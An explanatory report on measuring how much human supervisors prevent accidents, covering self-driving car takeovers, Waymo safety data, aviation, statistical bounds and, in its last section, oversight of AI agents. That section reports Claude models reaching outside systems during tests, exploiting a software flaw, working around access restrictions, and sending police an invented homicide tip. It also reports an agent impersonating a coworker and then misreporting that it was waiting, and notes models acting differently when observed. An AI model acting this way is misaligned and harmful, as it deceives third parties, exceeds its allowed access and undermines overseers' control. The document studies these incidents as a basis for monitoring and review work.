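| 16 seconds | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 1,400 |

The two models' estimates nearly agree when 8 seconds are available but differ by a factor of about 2,500 when 16 seconds are available. An experiment with 50 people could hardly distinguish the models, because under either one the most likely result is that nobody takes longer than 12 seconds. The lognormal model is probably closer to the truth, because Liang and colleagues found a long tail in takeover times, but it doesn't account for a supervisor who has fallen asleep and does not respond.

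Developers can use recordings of takeovers on real roads, such as those that Wang and Zhou analysed, to simulate how hard drivers brake and how soon the danger passes. But a simulated driver based only on these recordings would always take over eventually. Developers need another source for the probability that a driver never responds, which may be the most important number in the model for estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

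A simulation of remote assistance has to model the whole group of agents, because all the cars share them. Suppose 100 robotaxis are on the road and, at any given moment, each has a 1% chance of being stuck waiting more than two minutes for an answer. If the simulator draws each car's wait separately, it will practically never produce 20 stuck cars at once. But if the long waits all come from citywide events that affect every car, all 100 will be stuck 1% of the time. The simulator needs a limited pool of agents, a queue, and events that make many cars request help at once to reproduce an evening like the San Francisco power cut.

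## Estimating the reduction from operating records

Once a system is in use, its operating records can replace some of the forecasts. Prevented accidents are much harder to count than real ones because they leave no damage, injuries or insurance claims. Analysts have to find the moments when a person stepped in and then work out what would have happened otherwise. Self-driving test cars suit this analysis because they record what their sensors detected before and after each takeover.

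### Replaying what the test driver interrupted

Counterfactual replay means simulating what would have happened if a person had not intervened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) applies it to Waymo's cars around Phoenix. The cars drove 6.1 million miles with a trained operator behind the wheel in 2019, and 65,000 miles with nobody behind the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020. The results are for software that Waymo has long since replaced, but the method is still useful.

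For each takeover, the simulator starts the car at the last position and speed recorded under automatic control. It feeds the recorded sensor data to the software version the car was using that day and calculates where the car would have gone. If that path overlaps the recorded path of another road user, the two might have collided.

If the car's simulated path overlaps another road user's recorded path, the two might still have avoided each other, because the other road user was reacting to what the operator did. Suppose the car starts to slow for a pedestrian on the pavement, and the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and keeps up the speed. In a replay without the takeover, the car slows down and the vehicle behind, still following its recorded path, runs into it. A real driver would probably have braked. When paths overlap, Waymo therefore replaces the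 other road user's recorded path with a model of how people react to avoid collisions, and checks again for a collision.

The replay produced contact for fewer than 0.1% of takeovers. Schwall and colleagues report 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones. In two of the 29 simulated cases, a less severe contact also occurred in reality after the operator had taken over.

| Kind of contact | Actual | Simulated |
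|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| At an angle, mostly with turning or crossing vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist runs into the stopped car | 1 | 2 |
| Other vehicle reversing | 1 | 1 |
| All | 18 | 29 |

One of the actual contacts happened with nobody at the wheel, so the operators faced 46 contacts and prevented 27 of them. This gives a catch probability of 0.59 and a 2.4-fold reduction. The catch probability is close to the invented supervisor's 0.62 in earlier examples, but this is a coincidence.

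The average combines very different results for different kinds of contact. Operators prevented or softened 14 of the 15 contacts at an angle but only 2 of the 15 rear-end contacts. In nearly all the rear-end cases, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, often while it was waiting at a traffic light, and an operator can do little about that.

None of the 47 contacts was severe. Schwall and colleagues expected no injury from 30 of them and put the other 17 in the lowest injury class. Eight contacts, five of them simulated, were violent enough to set off an airbag in one of the vehicles. The study therefore gives a catch probability for bumps and moderate crashes, but not for fatal ones. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that 6.1 million miles is too few to draw meaningful conclusions about how often severe collisions happen.

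The counts also depend on how the analysts assume other people would react. In the head-on case, a driver came towards the Waymo car on the wrong side of the road late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo car brakes to a stop, but the other car hits it at 29 miles per hour because the analysts judged that its driver was too impaired or tired to react. If they had assumed a normal reaction, they might not have counted a crash.

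The simulation could also miss contacts that would have happened, and these errors could matter more. Waymo's model gives each road user a single fixed reaction, but real drivers are sometimes looking at a phone. The 29 simulated contacts came from fewer than 0.1% of takeovers, so there were more than 29,000 takeovers. If 1 in 1,000 of the harmless replays should have been a contact, the operators prevented another 29, and their catch probability was 0.75 instead of 0.59. That rate may be too high, because most takeovers were routine. Schwall and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed reaction with a range of reactions weighted by probability, which would at least make this uncertainty visible.

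The operators were also unusually good. Waymo chose people with good driving records, trained them, restricted their phone use and monitored them for drowsiness. The operator in the Tempe crash was supervised much less closely, and no one supervises a private owner overseeing a car.

### Newer uses of replay

Researchers have since used replay for other purposes. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) puts a simulated automated vehicle into situations taken from real crashes and classifies each result by the shortest time to collision. A time of zero is a crash, anything above that up to 0.5 is a near-crash, and two milder classes cover times up to 2.0. The other vehicle follows a predetermined path, so it never reacts to the automated vehicle.

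Waymo describes a study that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every simulated crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results estimate the effect of replacing a human driver with software. Estimating how much a person improves the software's safety requires a replay with the person removed, as in the 2020 study.

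AI models can now generate a continuation of a recorded scene, but checking their predictions is difficult because each real driving episode has only one outcome. The benchmark in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) runs a scene in a conventional simulator, then reruns it with the car moving differently and uses the second run as the correct answer. Everything else in the scene repeats exactly, so a model could do well on this benchmark and still be poor at predicting how other drivers respond, which is the weak point of the 2020 counts.

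Replay is still needed even with a large collection of real takeovers. Wang and Zhou note that their observations do not establish how a conflict would have developed if the car's assistance had stayed on.

### What pilots prevent

Airline pilots handle malfunctions far more often than they crash. Holbrook and Null, at NASA, cite observations that flight crews intervene to manage aircraft malfunctions on 20% of normal flights. They also cite the better-known figure that human error plays a part in up to 80% of accidents.

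The pilots' union ALPA turns such figures into a striking ratio. According to ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), there were about 629,000 successful jet flights for every accident between 2007 and 2016, and pilots intervened more than 157,000 times for each accident to which human error contributed. The figure follows from the two percentages:

$$\frac{629{,}000 \times 0.20}{0.80} \approx 157{,}000.$$

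This is a count of interventions, and nobody knows how many of them prevented an accident. If 1 in 1,000 of the malfunctions would have ended in an accident without a pilot, pilots prevented about 157 accidents for each one to which human error contributed. If the share was 1 in a million, human error contributed to about six accidents for each one that pilots prevented. The first assumption seems much closer to the truth for today's airliners, which depend on their crews to handle many faults. But the 20% figure can't confirm this, because it doesn't distinguish minor faults from engine fires.

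Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) explain in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* that better data are scarce because airlines and regulators collect a lot of information about errors and very little about successes. Pilots and controllers told the researchers that they seldom report handling a disturbance because they consider it part of the job.

Flight recordings could help solve this problem. The NASA team found flights in which the aircraft was on course to be too fast at 1,000 feet, but the pilots corrected it beforehand, for example by selecting a new speed or descending more slowly. An airline could look for every flight with the same early signs and compare those on which pilots acted with those on which they didn't. This would give a catch probability for excessive speed. Estimating the effect on accidents would also require knowing how often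 a fast approach ends in a crash.

Changing the number of pilots would provide a more direct comparison. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on two proposals for large airliners. The milder one would have a single pilot at the controls during the cruise, and the other would have only one pilot on the aircraft for the whole flight. *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) sets out the results of risk assessments by Dutch and German aerospace researchers. The researchers concluded that, with current cockpits, equal safety with one pilot "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" (quoted in AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research*, 2025).

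The international pilots' federation IFALPA opposes having only one pilot at the controls. Its main concerns are workload, small problems growing into errors, fatigue, security, and the chance that the lone pilot becomes incapacitated. These are plausible reasons to keep two pilots, but although the research hasn't shown that one pilot is as safe as two, it also hasn't measured how many accidents the second pilot prevents. Because the comparison is between one pilot and two, even a precise result would not show how much safer a flight is with a pilot than with none.

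### Why famous rescues give no rate

Stanislav Petrov's judgment in 1983 shows that a person can recognise a machine's false alarm in extreme danger, but a single case is almost no evidence of how often people do so. Even if the case is treated as a fair sample, one success in one trial gives a 95% lower limit of only 0.05 for the catch probability, because an officer who was right 5% of the time would still succeed in one such case out of 20.

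The Petrov case isn't a fair sample either, because it is known mainly for his having been right. Other officers could have passed on false warnings that their superiors then dismissed, and the public might never have heard of them. To estimate a rate, an analyst would need a list of all such warnings, regardless of how they ended. The analyst would also need to know what the superiors would have done, which is unknown even in Petrov's case.

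Holbrook and colleagues illustrate the same kind of error with a wartime example. Analysts plotted the bullet holes in Allied aircraft that had returned from missions and assumed that the places with the most holes needed more armour. The statistician Abraham Wald argued for armouring the places without holes, since aircraft hit there had not come back. Accident files leave out the failures that people caught, while accounts of famous rescues leave out the ones they missed. Neither source is enough to calculate the share of failures that people catch.

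### The rule of three

Some catastrophes have never happened, so there is nothing to count or replay. A record without any can still put an upper limit on how often they occur. If events happen independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of seeing none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

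$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a fleet has driven n miles without a death, the 95% upper confidence bound on its death rate is about 3/n deaths per mile, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a fleet that has driven 30 million miles without a death, the bound is 1 death per 10 million miles, though the true rate may be far lower.

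Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND used this reasoning in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time, so showing that driverless cars are at least as safe would take

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

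The same rule shows why EASA could hardly have relied on trial flights. Airlines would have to complete about 1.9 million flights with one pilot at the controls, without an accident, to show that the accident rate was no higher than the standard of one per 629,000 flights.

The rarity of dangerous situations also makes it hard to measure how reliably operators catch them. To show that operators miss fewer than 1 in 100, a company needs a record of about 300 in a row without a miss. Waymo's test cars had 46 potential contacts in 6.1 million miles, so at that rate they would need to drive about 40 million miles to have 300. Most of those would be minor, and operators may be better or worse at preventing deaths than at preventing scrapes.

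The rule assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful for a system that changes with every software update. Miles driven with last year's software are evidence about this year's software only if the update did not make anything worse.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so analysts can try to infer the crash rate from the near-miss rate. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a data set. One of its main results is that, for most kinds of data, the amounts by which values exceed a high enough threshold approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution.

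For cars, suppose a near miss is any encounter in which the time to collision falls below 1 second, and let $y$ be how far below 1 second it falls. A crash is then a near miss in which $y$ reaches 1. The distribution gives

$$P(Y > y) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the typical size of the excess and $\xi$ sets the shape of the tail. If $\xi$ is negative, there is a worst possible value. If it is positive, the tail is heavy, as with the nuclear accident costs. At $\xi = 0$ the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$.

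Now imagine a fleet with 400 near misses in a million miles and $\sigma = 0.1$ seconds.

| Shape $\xi$ | Share of near misses that end in a crash | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | none | no crashes |
| 0 | 1 in 22,000 | 55 million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,024 | 2.6 million |

The three cases look almost identical in ordinary data. In each, about half of the near misses never fall below 0.93 seconds. With 400 near misses, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.05, so a best estimate of 0 would be compatible with every row of the table. The method can give an estimate years before there are enough crashes to count, but that estimate may be wrong by a factor of 20 or more.

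Data on more near misses would narrow the range but wouldn't test the assumption that crashes are extreme versions of near misses. The assumption is reasonable for following too closely, where a slightly later reaction turns a near miss into a collision. It is much less reasonable for a car that doesn't detect a pedestrian, or for a faulty update that disables the brakes, because the crash may happen without a series of near misses before it.

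Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, raise a similar doubt about predicting deaths from milder crashes. Their example is a defective update that causes a cluster of severe crashes before the company can withdraw it.

When a person supervises the car, their braking keeps many near misses from becoming crashes. Extrapolating from near misses to crashes therefore gives the crash rate of the car and its supervisor together. To estimate the rate for the car alone, an analyst would first have to replay every near miss without the braking.

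### Conservative Bayesian inference

Developers usually have evidence of safety beyond the driving record, such as simulations and proofs. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the record, but it normally requires a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the driving starts. Nobody can justify such a detailed prior for a new system, and for very rare events the conclusion may depend mostly on the prior.

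Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have applied a more cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference, to automated driving. The assessor states only one or two prior beliefs, such as "we are 50% sure that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate". The method then considers every prior that fits these beliefs and uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the rate in the assessor's statement, $\theta$ the assessor's confidence in it, and $p$ the higher rate that the system must not exceed. After $n$ miles without a death, the confidence that the true rate is at most $p$ is at least

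$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}.$$

The worst prior puts all the favourable probability at $\varepsilon$, the highest rate the statement allows. It puts the rest just above $p$, because a system that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to detect by driving. With $p$ at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and $\varepsilon$ at a tenth of that, reaching 95% confidence requires driving the following distances without a death.

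| Confidence before driving | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

An assessor who starts at 50% needs slightly more miles than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, so the method saves driving only when the earlier evidence is strong. A developer could choose 90% merely because it gives a convenient result, but the table makes the effect of that choice easy to see, whereas a full prior can hide it.

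Once a single death has occurred, the assessor must also state a lowest believable rate above zero to get a useful answer. Otherwise, the worst prior could put all the favourable probability at a rate of zero, which the death has ruled out, and no confidence would remain.

Conservative Bayesian inference doesn't require guessing the shape of the prior. Unlike extreme value theory, it also doesn't assume that near misses and crashes follow the same distribution. But in this form, like the rule of three, it assumes that events are independent and occur at a constant rate. It also treats every fatal event alike, whether it kills one person or a hundred.

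### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes causing death or serious injury per million miles, against a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas.

The rate of 0.01 is heavily rounded, so the number of crashes behind it matters. Waymo also gives the reduction as 94.82%, or 55 fewer crashes than the benchmark predicts. These figures fit only if there were 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The city figures imply that two of the three happened in the San Francisco area and one in Phoenix.

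For a count of 3 crashes, the exact 95% Poisson confidence interval is 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, or about 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles. If we treat the human-driving benchmark as exact, the reduction is between 85% and 99%.

Crashes with any reported injury and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also each 82% less frequent than the benchmark. The rate for injury crashes was 0.67 per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.77. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed analysis, had already found statistically significant reductions after 56.7 million miles, including for serious injuries.

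The count of serious crashes may be too low. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report records a death or an incapacitating injury, and it marks the case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. If three of the unknown cases were serious, the rate would double, though the reduction would still be about 90%. Recent changes to federal reporting rules are less of a concern because, according to Waymo (2025), they removed many minor crashes from the data but still require reports of crashes with injuries or airbag deployments.

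Waymo supplies the mileage and publishes the comparison, so independent checks are important. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers up to the end of 2024. The researchers, from IIHS, an institute funded by insurers, read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. By this measure, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The smaller reduction is consistent with Waymo's comparison because this measure includes many crashes without injuries. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, describes the cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

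The human benchmark is also open to dispute because it includes drunk and distracted drivers and many old cars. Koopman and Widen warn of a "risk subsidy", in which modern equipment such as automatic emergency braking makes a vehicle safer while the computer driver makes it more dangerous, and the vehicle still compares well with an older fleet. There is some evidence against this in Waymo's case. According to Waymo's summary of a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

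Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. Teoh and colleagues found that nobody was aboard the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes they counted, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not a car has passengers, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by a similar proportion. Empty seats are therefore unlikely to explain most of the reduction.

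The results apply to the conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, none of the five areas gets much snow, and the benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also pointed to Waymo's reliance on roads it has mapped in advance.

Koopman and Widen object more fundamentally to judging safety by total harm. In one of their hypotheticals, driverless cars halve the number of deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. Waymo's figures are reassuring, with 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists, but they can't show whether a small group, such as children at bus stops, faces more danger than before.

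Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Its total has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a record without deaths, and Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately from those that cause serious injuries.

Miles are also the wrong unit for failures that affect the whole fleet at once. Koopman and Widen warned in 2024 that a large power cut or a botched software update could disable hundreds of cars together. For the risk of a faulty update, each release counts as one trial, however many miles the cars then drive. If a company had sent 100 updates to its entire fleet without a disaster, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3% on the risk of disaster per update. That is a weak guarantee, and driving another hundred million miles with the same software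 would not lower the limit.

Some harm doesn't appear in the crash record. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched a Waymo vehicle. When a stopped car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes during the San Francisco power cut, any harm to the patient would not have counted in that comparison.

### Separating the person's share

All 271.3 million miles come from cars that could ask remote agents for help, so the three serious crashes are the result of the software and the agents together. The agents might have prevented 50 more serious crashes, or none, and an agent's wrong answer at the Austin school bus shows that they can also add risk. Comparing Waymo with human drivers doesn't show how many crashes the agents prevented or caused, because they were available on every Waymo trip.

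The right comparison is between the same cars, running the same software in the same situations, with and without the agents' answers. Withholding answers on public roads could be dangerous, but each time a car sends a question, it could record what it would do if no answer came. Analysts could then simulate that action, as Schwall and colleagues did in 2020 for cases where test drivers intervened, and compare the result with what happened after the answer. They would count both the crashes that agents prevented and the crashes that agents caused. This simulation would be harder than the 2020 one because a stopped car may wait for minutes, and predictions of what other road users will do become less reliable with every second.

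Waymo may already have a natural experiment, because agents take varying amounts of time to reply. If some cars wait longer only because the agents are busy, some questions will be answered before the car acts alone and other, similar questions will not. Comparing the two groups would give an estimate of the reduction without withholding help from anyone. The comparison would fail when the event that makes the agents busy also makes the roads more dangerous, as a power cut does.

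To estimate how much a supervisor inside the car reduces crashes, researchers can compare crash rates over supervised and driverless miles. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month, place and type of operation, including whether a supervisor was in the car or remote. Even with that data, a simple comparison would mislead, because companies tend to put supervisors in cars with the newest software and on the least familiar roads. Supervised cars could then crash more often even if every supervisor made their car safer. The comparison would need to use miles driven with the same software, on the same streets and at the same times of day.

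Even a well-matched comparison would require a lot of driving. If a supervisor halves the rate of serious crashes, researchers would need about 49 serious crashes in the driverless group to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. At Waymo's current serious-crash rate, that would take 4.4 billion miles in each group. Detecting the same reduction in crashes with any injury would take about 73 million miles in each group, which a large company could manage. But that comparison would measure how well supervisors prevent ordinary injuries, and researchers would still have to make an assumption about how well supervisors prevent rare disasters.

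Outsiders can't begin on the remote agents' share, because the companies refuse to publish how often their cars ask for help.

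## Human intervention in AI agents that act through software

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out, for example by running code, sending messages or operating an online account. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) contrast such agents with AI that only gives advice. The user sets the goal, but the agent works out how to reach it and can recruit other AI systems and make payments directly. The intervention chain is the same as for a car or a chemical plant, but the supervisor has far more actions to judge and fewer visible signs that something is wrong.

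### Fast, numerous and sometimes irreversible actions

Suppose an agent takes an action every two seconds and a person needs 20 seconds to judge one. The agent takes 1,800 actions an hour and the person can judge 180, so nine out of ten go unchecked. Adding a second copy of the agent halves the share the person can check.

Some actions that software agents take can't be undone. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that a company can reset a test database but can't unsend a message. Agents may also repeat an action by mistake. If an agent pays a bill and the confirmation never arrives, it may pay again, and a human supervisor might easily miss the second payment because it looks as legitimate as the first. In UndoBench, a benchmark cited by Wang and colleagues, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the outside effect in 53% of trials.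 In another benchmark, LIMBO, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when each request carried a label that let the receiving service recognise repeats.

Copies of an agent can also share a mistake. During cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in four incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), one outside partner had built all the tests involved. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet. Every copy running in that environment would have had the same false information.

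### Approving single actions

When an agent must wait for approval, a person doesn't have to act quickly to stop it. Early commercial agents relied heavily on frequent checks. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents. Of the 60 systems in pilot or full use for which they report step counts, 68% ran fewer than 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than 5. The paper's abstract gives the 68% as "at most 10", so it is unclear whether that figure includes systems that run exactly 10 steps. Wang and colleagues repeat the 68% without mentioning that it is based on 60 of the survey's 86 systems.

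An intervention in this survey can be a routine check, so the figures measure how often people can prevent harm, not how often they do. The survey probably over-represents the researchers' professional networks. According to research that Wang and colleagues cite, the length of task that agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019, so developers may allow longer runs now than when the survey closed in October 2025.

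A limit on steps is a crude protection, because one step may read a file and the next may transfer money. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. A check after every 10 steps would have interrupted a person nine times. Requiring approval only for outside changes would have interrupted them twice, both times for an action that was wrong.

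People are also more likely to read requests when there are fewer of them. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people stop exercising independent judgement and "just rubber-stamp" what the AI suggests. This fits the interviews described earlier, in which regular users checked an AI system less after it had been doing well.

A high approval rate is weak evidence that users approve requests without checking them. A user who approves 98 of every 100 requests may have rejected the only two harmful ones, or may have rejected two of four and let the other two through. Interruption rates are just as ambiguous, since a fall could mean that the agent has improved or that its user has stopped watching. To check whether users are paying attention, a company could insert requests it knows to be harmful and count how many of them users reject, as airports test their screeners with fake weapons.

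### How much review a reliability target takes

A company can also let the agent finish its work and have a person review only the doubtful results. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much review this takes. It tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system stated its confidence in each answer. Answers below a chosen confidence level went to a human reviewer, and the rest were accepted without review.

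If the system keeps a share $c$ of the cases and is right in a share $a$ of those, and reviewers are right in a share $h$ of the others, the overall reliability is

$$R = ca + (1-c)h.$$

Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's cut-off on half the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified if the test showed with 95% confidence that at least 76% of final answers would be right. Two systems that were almost equally accurate without help needed quite different amounts of review.

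| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Right without any review | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Cases sent to a reviewer | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Right among the cases not reviewed | 84% | 78% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy at which the system qualifies | 67.7% | 80.5% |

Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence better predicted its mistakes. Accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer either model, but GPT-5.4 would create a third more work for a company's reviewers.

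No clinician reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, and they state that their results depend on this assumption. The figure could be too high, because reviewers receive the cases in which the system was least confident, and those may be hard for people too. If reviewers were right only 60% of the time, the estimated reliability would drop to 77% for Sonnet 5 and 71% for GPT-5.4, and neither would qualify.

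The amount of review also depends on how finely a system grades its confidence. Two other systems, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, were equally accurate without help, and Qwen's confidence was a better guide to whether it was right. Yet reviewers had to check 61.9% of Qwen's cases and only 33.9% of MiniMax's, because Qwen's nearest available cut-off sent them far more cases than the target required. Small differences in the amount of review at a single target therefore mean little.

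Review based on confidence cannot catch confident mistakes. Of the 375 test cases, Sonnet 5 would keep about 264 without human review, and about 43 of those answers would be wrong. A hospital might accept that in an audit of old records, but probably not from an agent that changed drug doses. Under the 90% assumption, a target above 90% cannot be met even if people review every case.

### Reviewing samples

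Reviewing a random sample avoids relying on the agent's confidence. It works well against errors that repeat and poorly against a single disastrous one. Suppose reviewers examine a share $s$ of all actions and recognise a harmful one with probability $d$. If the same harmful action happens $k$ times a day and reviewers work $T$ days behind the agent, the average number of harmful actions before somebody discovers the problem is

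$$\frac{1}{sd} + kT.$$

If reviewers check 10% of an agent's actions and recognize half of the harmful ones they check, an agent that takes 50 harmful actions a day will take an average of 20 before one is recognized. A one-day delay adds another 50, for a total of 70. Doubling the sample lowers the total to 60, while cutting the delay to an hour lowers it to about 22. If the harmful action happens only once, reviewers checking a 10% sample have a 5% chance of catching it, and by then it has already taken effect.

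Reviewers who read the whole record of a run may find warnings that the agents ignored. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 60 of those no agent acted on it. An AI model classified the runs and no human checked its consistency, so the exact counts are uncertain. The study included only failed runs, so it can't show how many false alarms reviewers would raise in successful ones.

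A large company can have more records than people can read. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three incidents. That search missed some transcripts, and in August 2026 the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. A person reading one of these a minute would need more than 75 working years. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, though a reviewer from the same family of models as the agents it checks may miss some of the same problems they do.

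### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which described the murder and had a form for witnesses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model reported seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer.

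The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. Nobody had to approve what the model sent. A person who saw the message beside the web page would have had a good chance of stopping it.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them nine days later. They found it in their website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

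The spam filter prevented the harm without human involvement. If the tip had reached a detective in July, someone would have had to intervene before the detective acted on it, perhaps within a day or two. Finding it in September would have been too late to prevent a wasted search or the questioning of an innocent person. Reed and colleagues argue more generally that supervision after the event becomes ineffective for managing the risks of autonomous AI. It can still prevent repetitions, and Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

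The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents. It attributes most of them to persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. Such an agent may try another route when one action is blocked, so the system should sometimes respond to a blocked action by ending the task or referring it to a person.

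### Interruption and shutdown

Wang and colleagues use an invented example to show how much early correction can achieve. At each step, an error-free run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. If nothing removes errors, about 10% of runs last 100 steps without such a failure. If each step has a 25% chance of removing an existing error, about 60% do. If that chance is 5%, the same model gives about 30%.

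At 25%, correction takes four steps on average, which is only eight seconds for an agent that acts every two seconds. A person watching the screen will rarely be that fast. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic alternative for its tests, a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks it before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, who can then investigate without having to keep up with the agent. But the classifier would probably not have stopped the police tip, because that model was supposed to be using the internet.

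Stopping an agent can leave work half finished. If it has transferred money but not recorded the transfer, whoever takes over has to find out what has already happened. Restarting the agent from a copy saved before the transfer can make things worse, because it may send the money again. A saved copy also keeps any mistake the agent had already made. In Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs, restoring the agents to just before the original error would have been enough in only 35. In most of the rest, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the restored agents would have repeated the error.

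Shutting down every copy limits the total harm from a shared fault. For software agents, this means stopping the programs and cancelling their access to accounts and payment systems, because messages or transactions already in a queue may still go through. The operator also has to be willing to go without the agents. If a hospital relies on them to manage appointments and has no staff left who can do the work by hand, a shutdown will also harm patients, and managers may hesitate to order one.

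### Failures that depend on observation

Unlike a car's brakes, an AI model can respond to signs that it is being tested, which weakens the statistical methods used for other machines. By the rule of three, a developer who runs 3,000 tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate in such tests is below 1 in 1,000. If the model behaves differently in real use, that limit applies only to tests, however many the developer runs.

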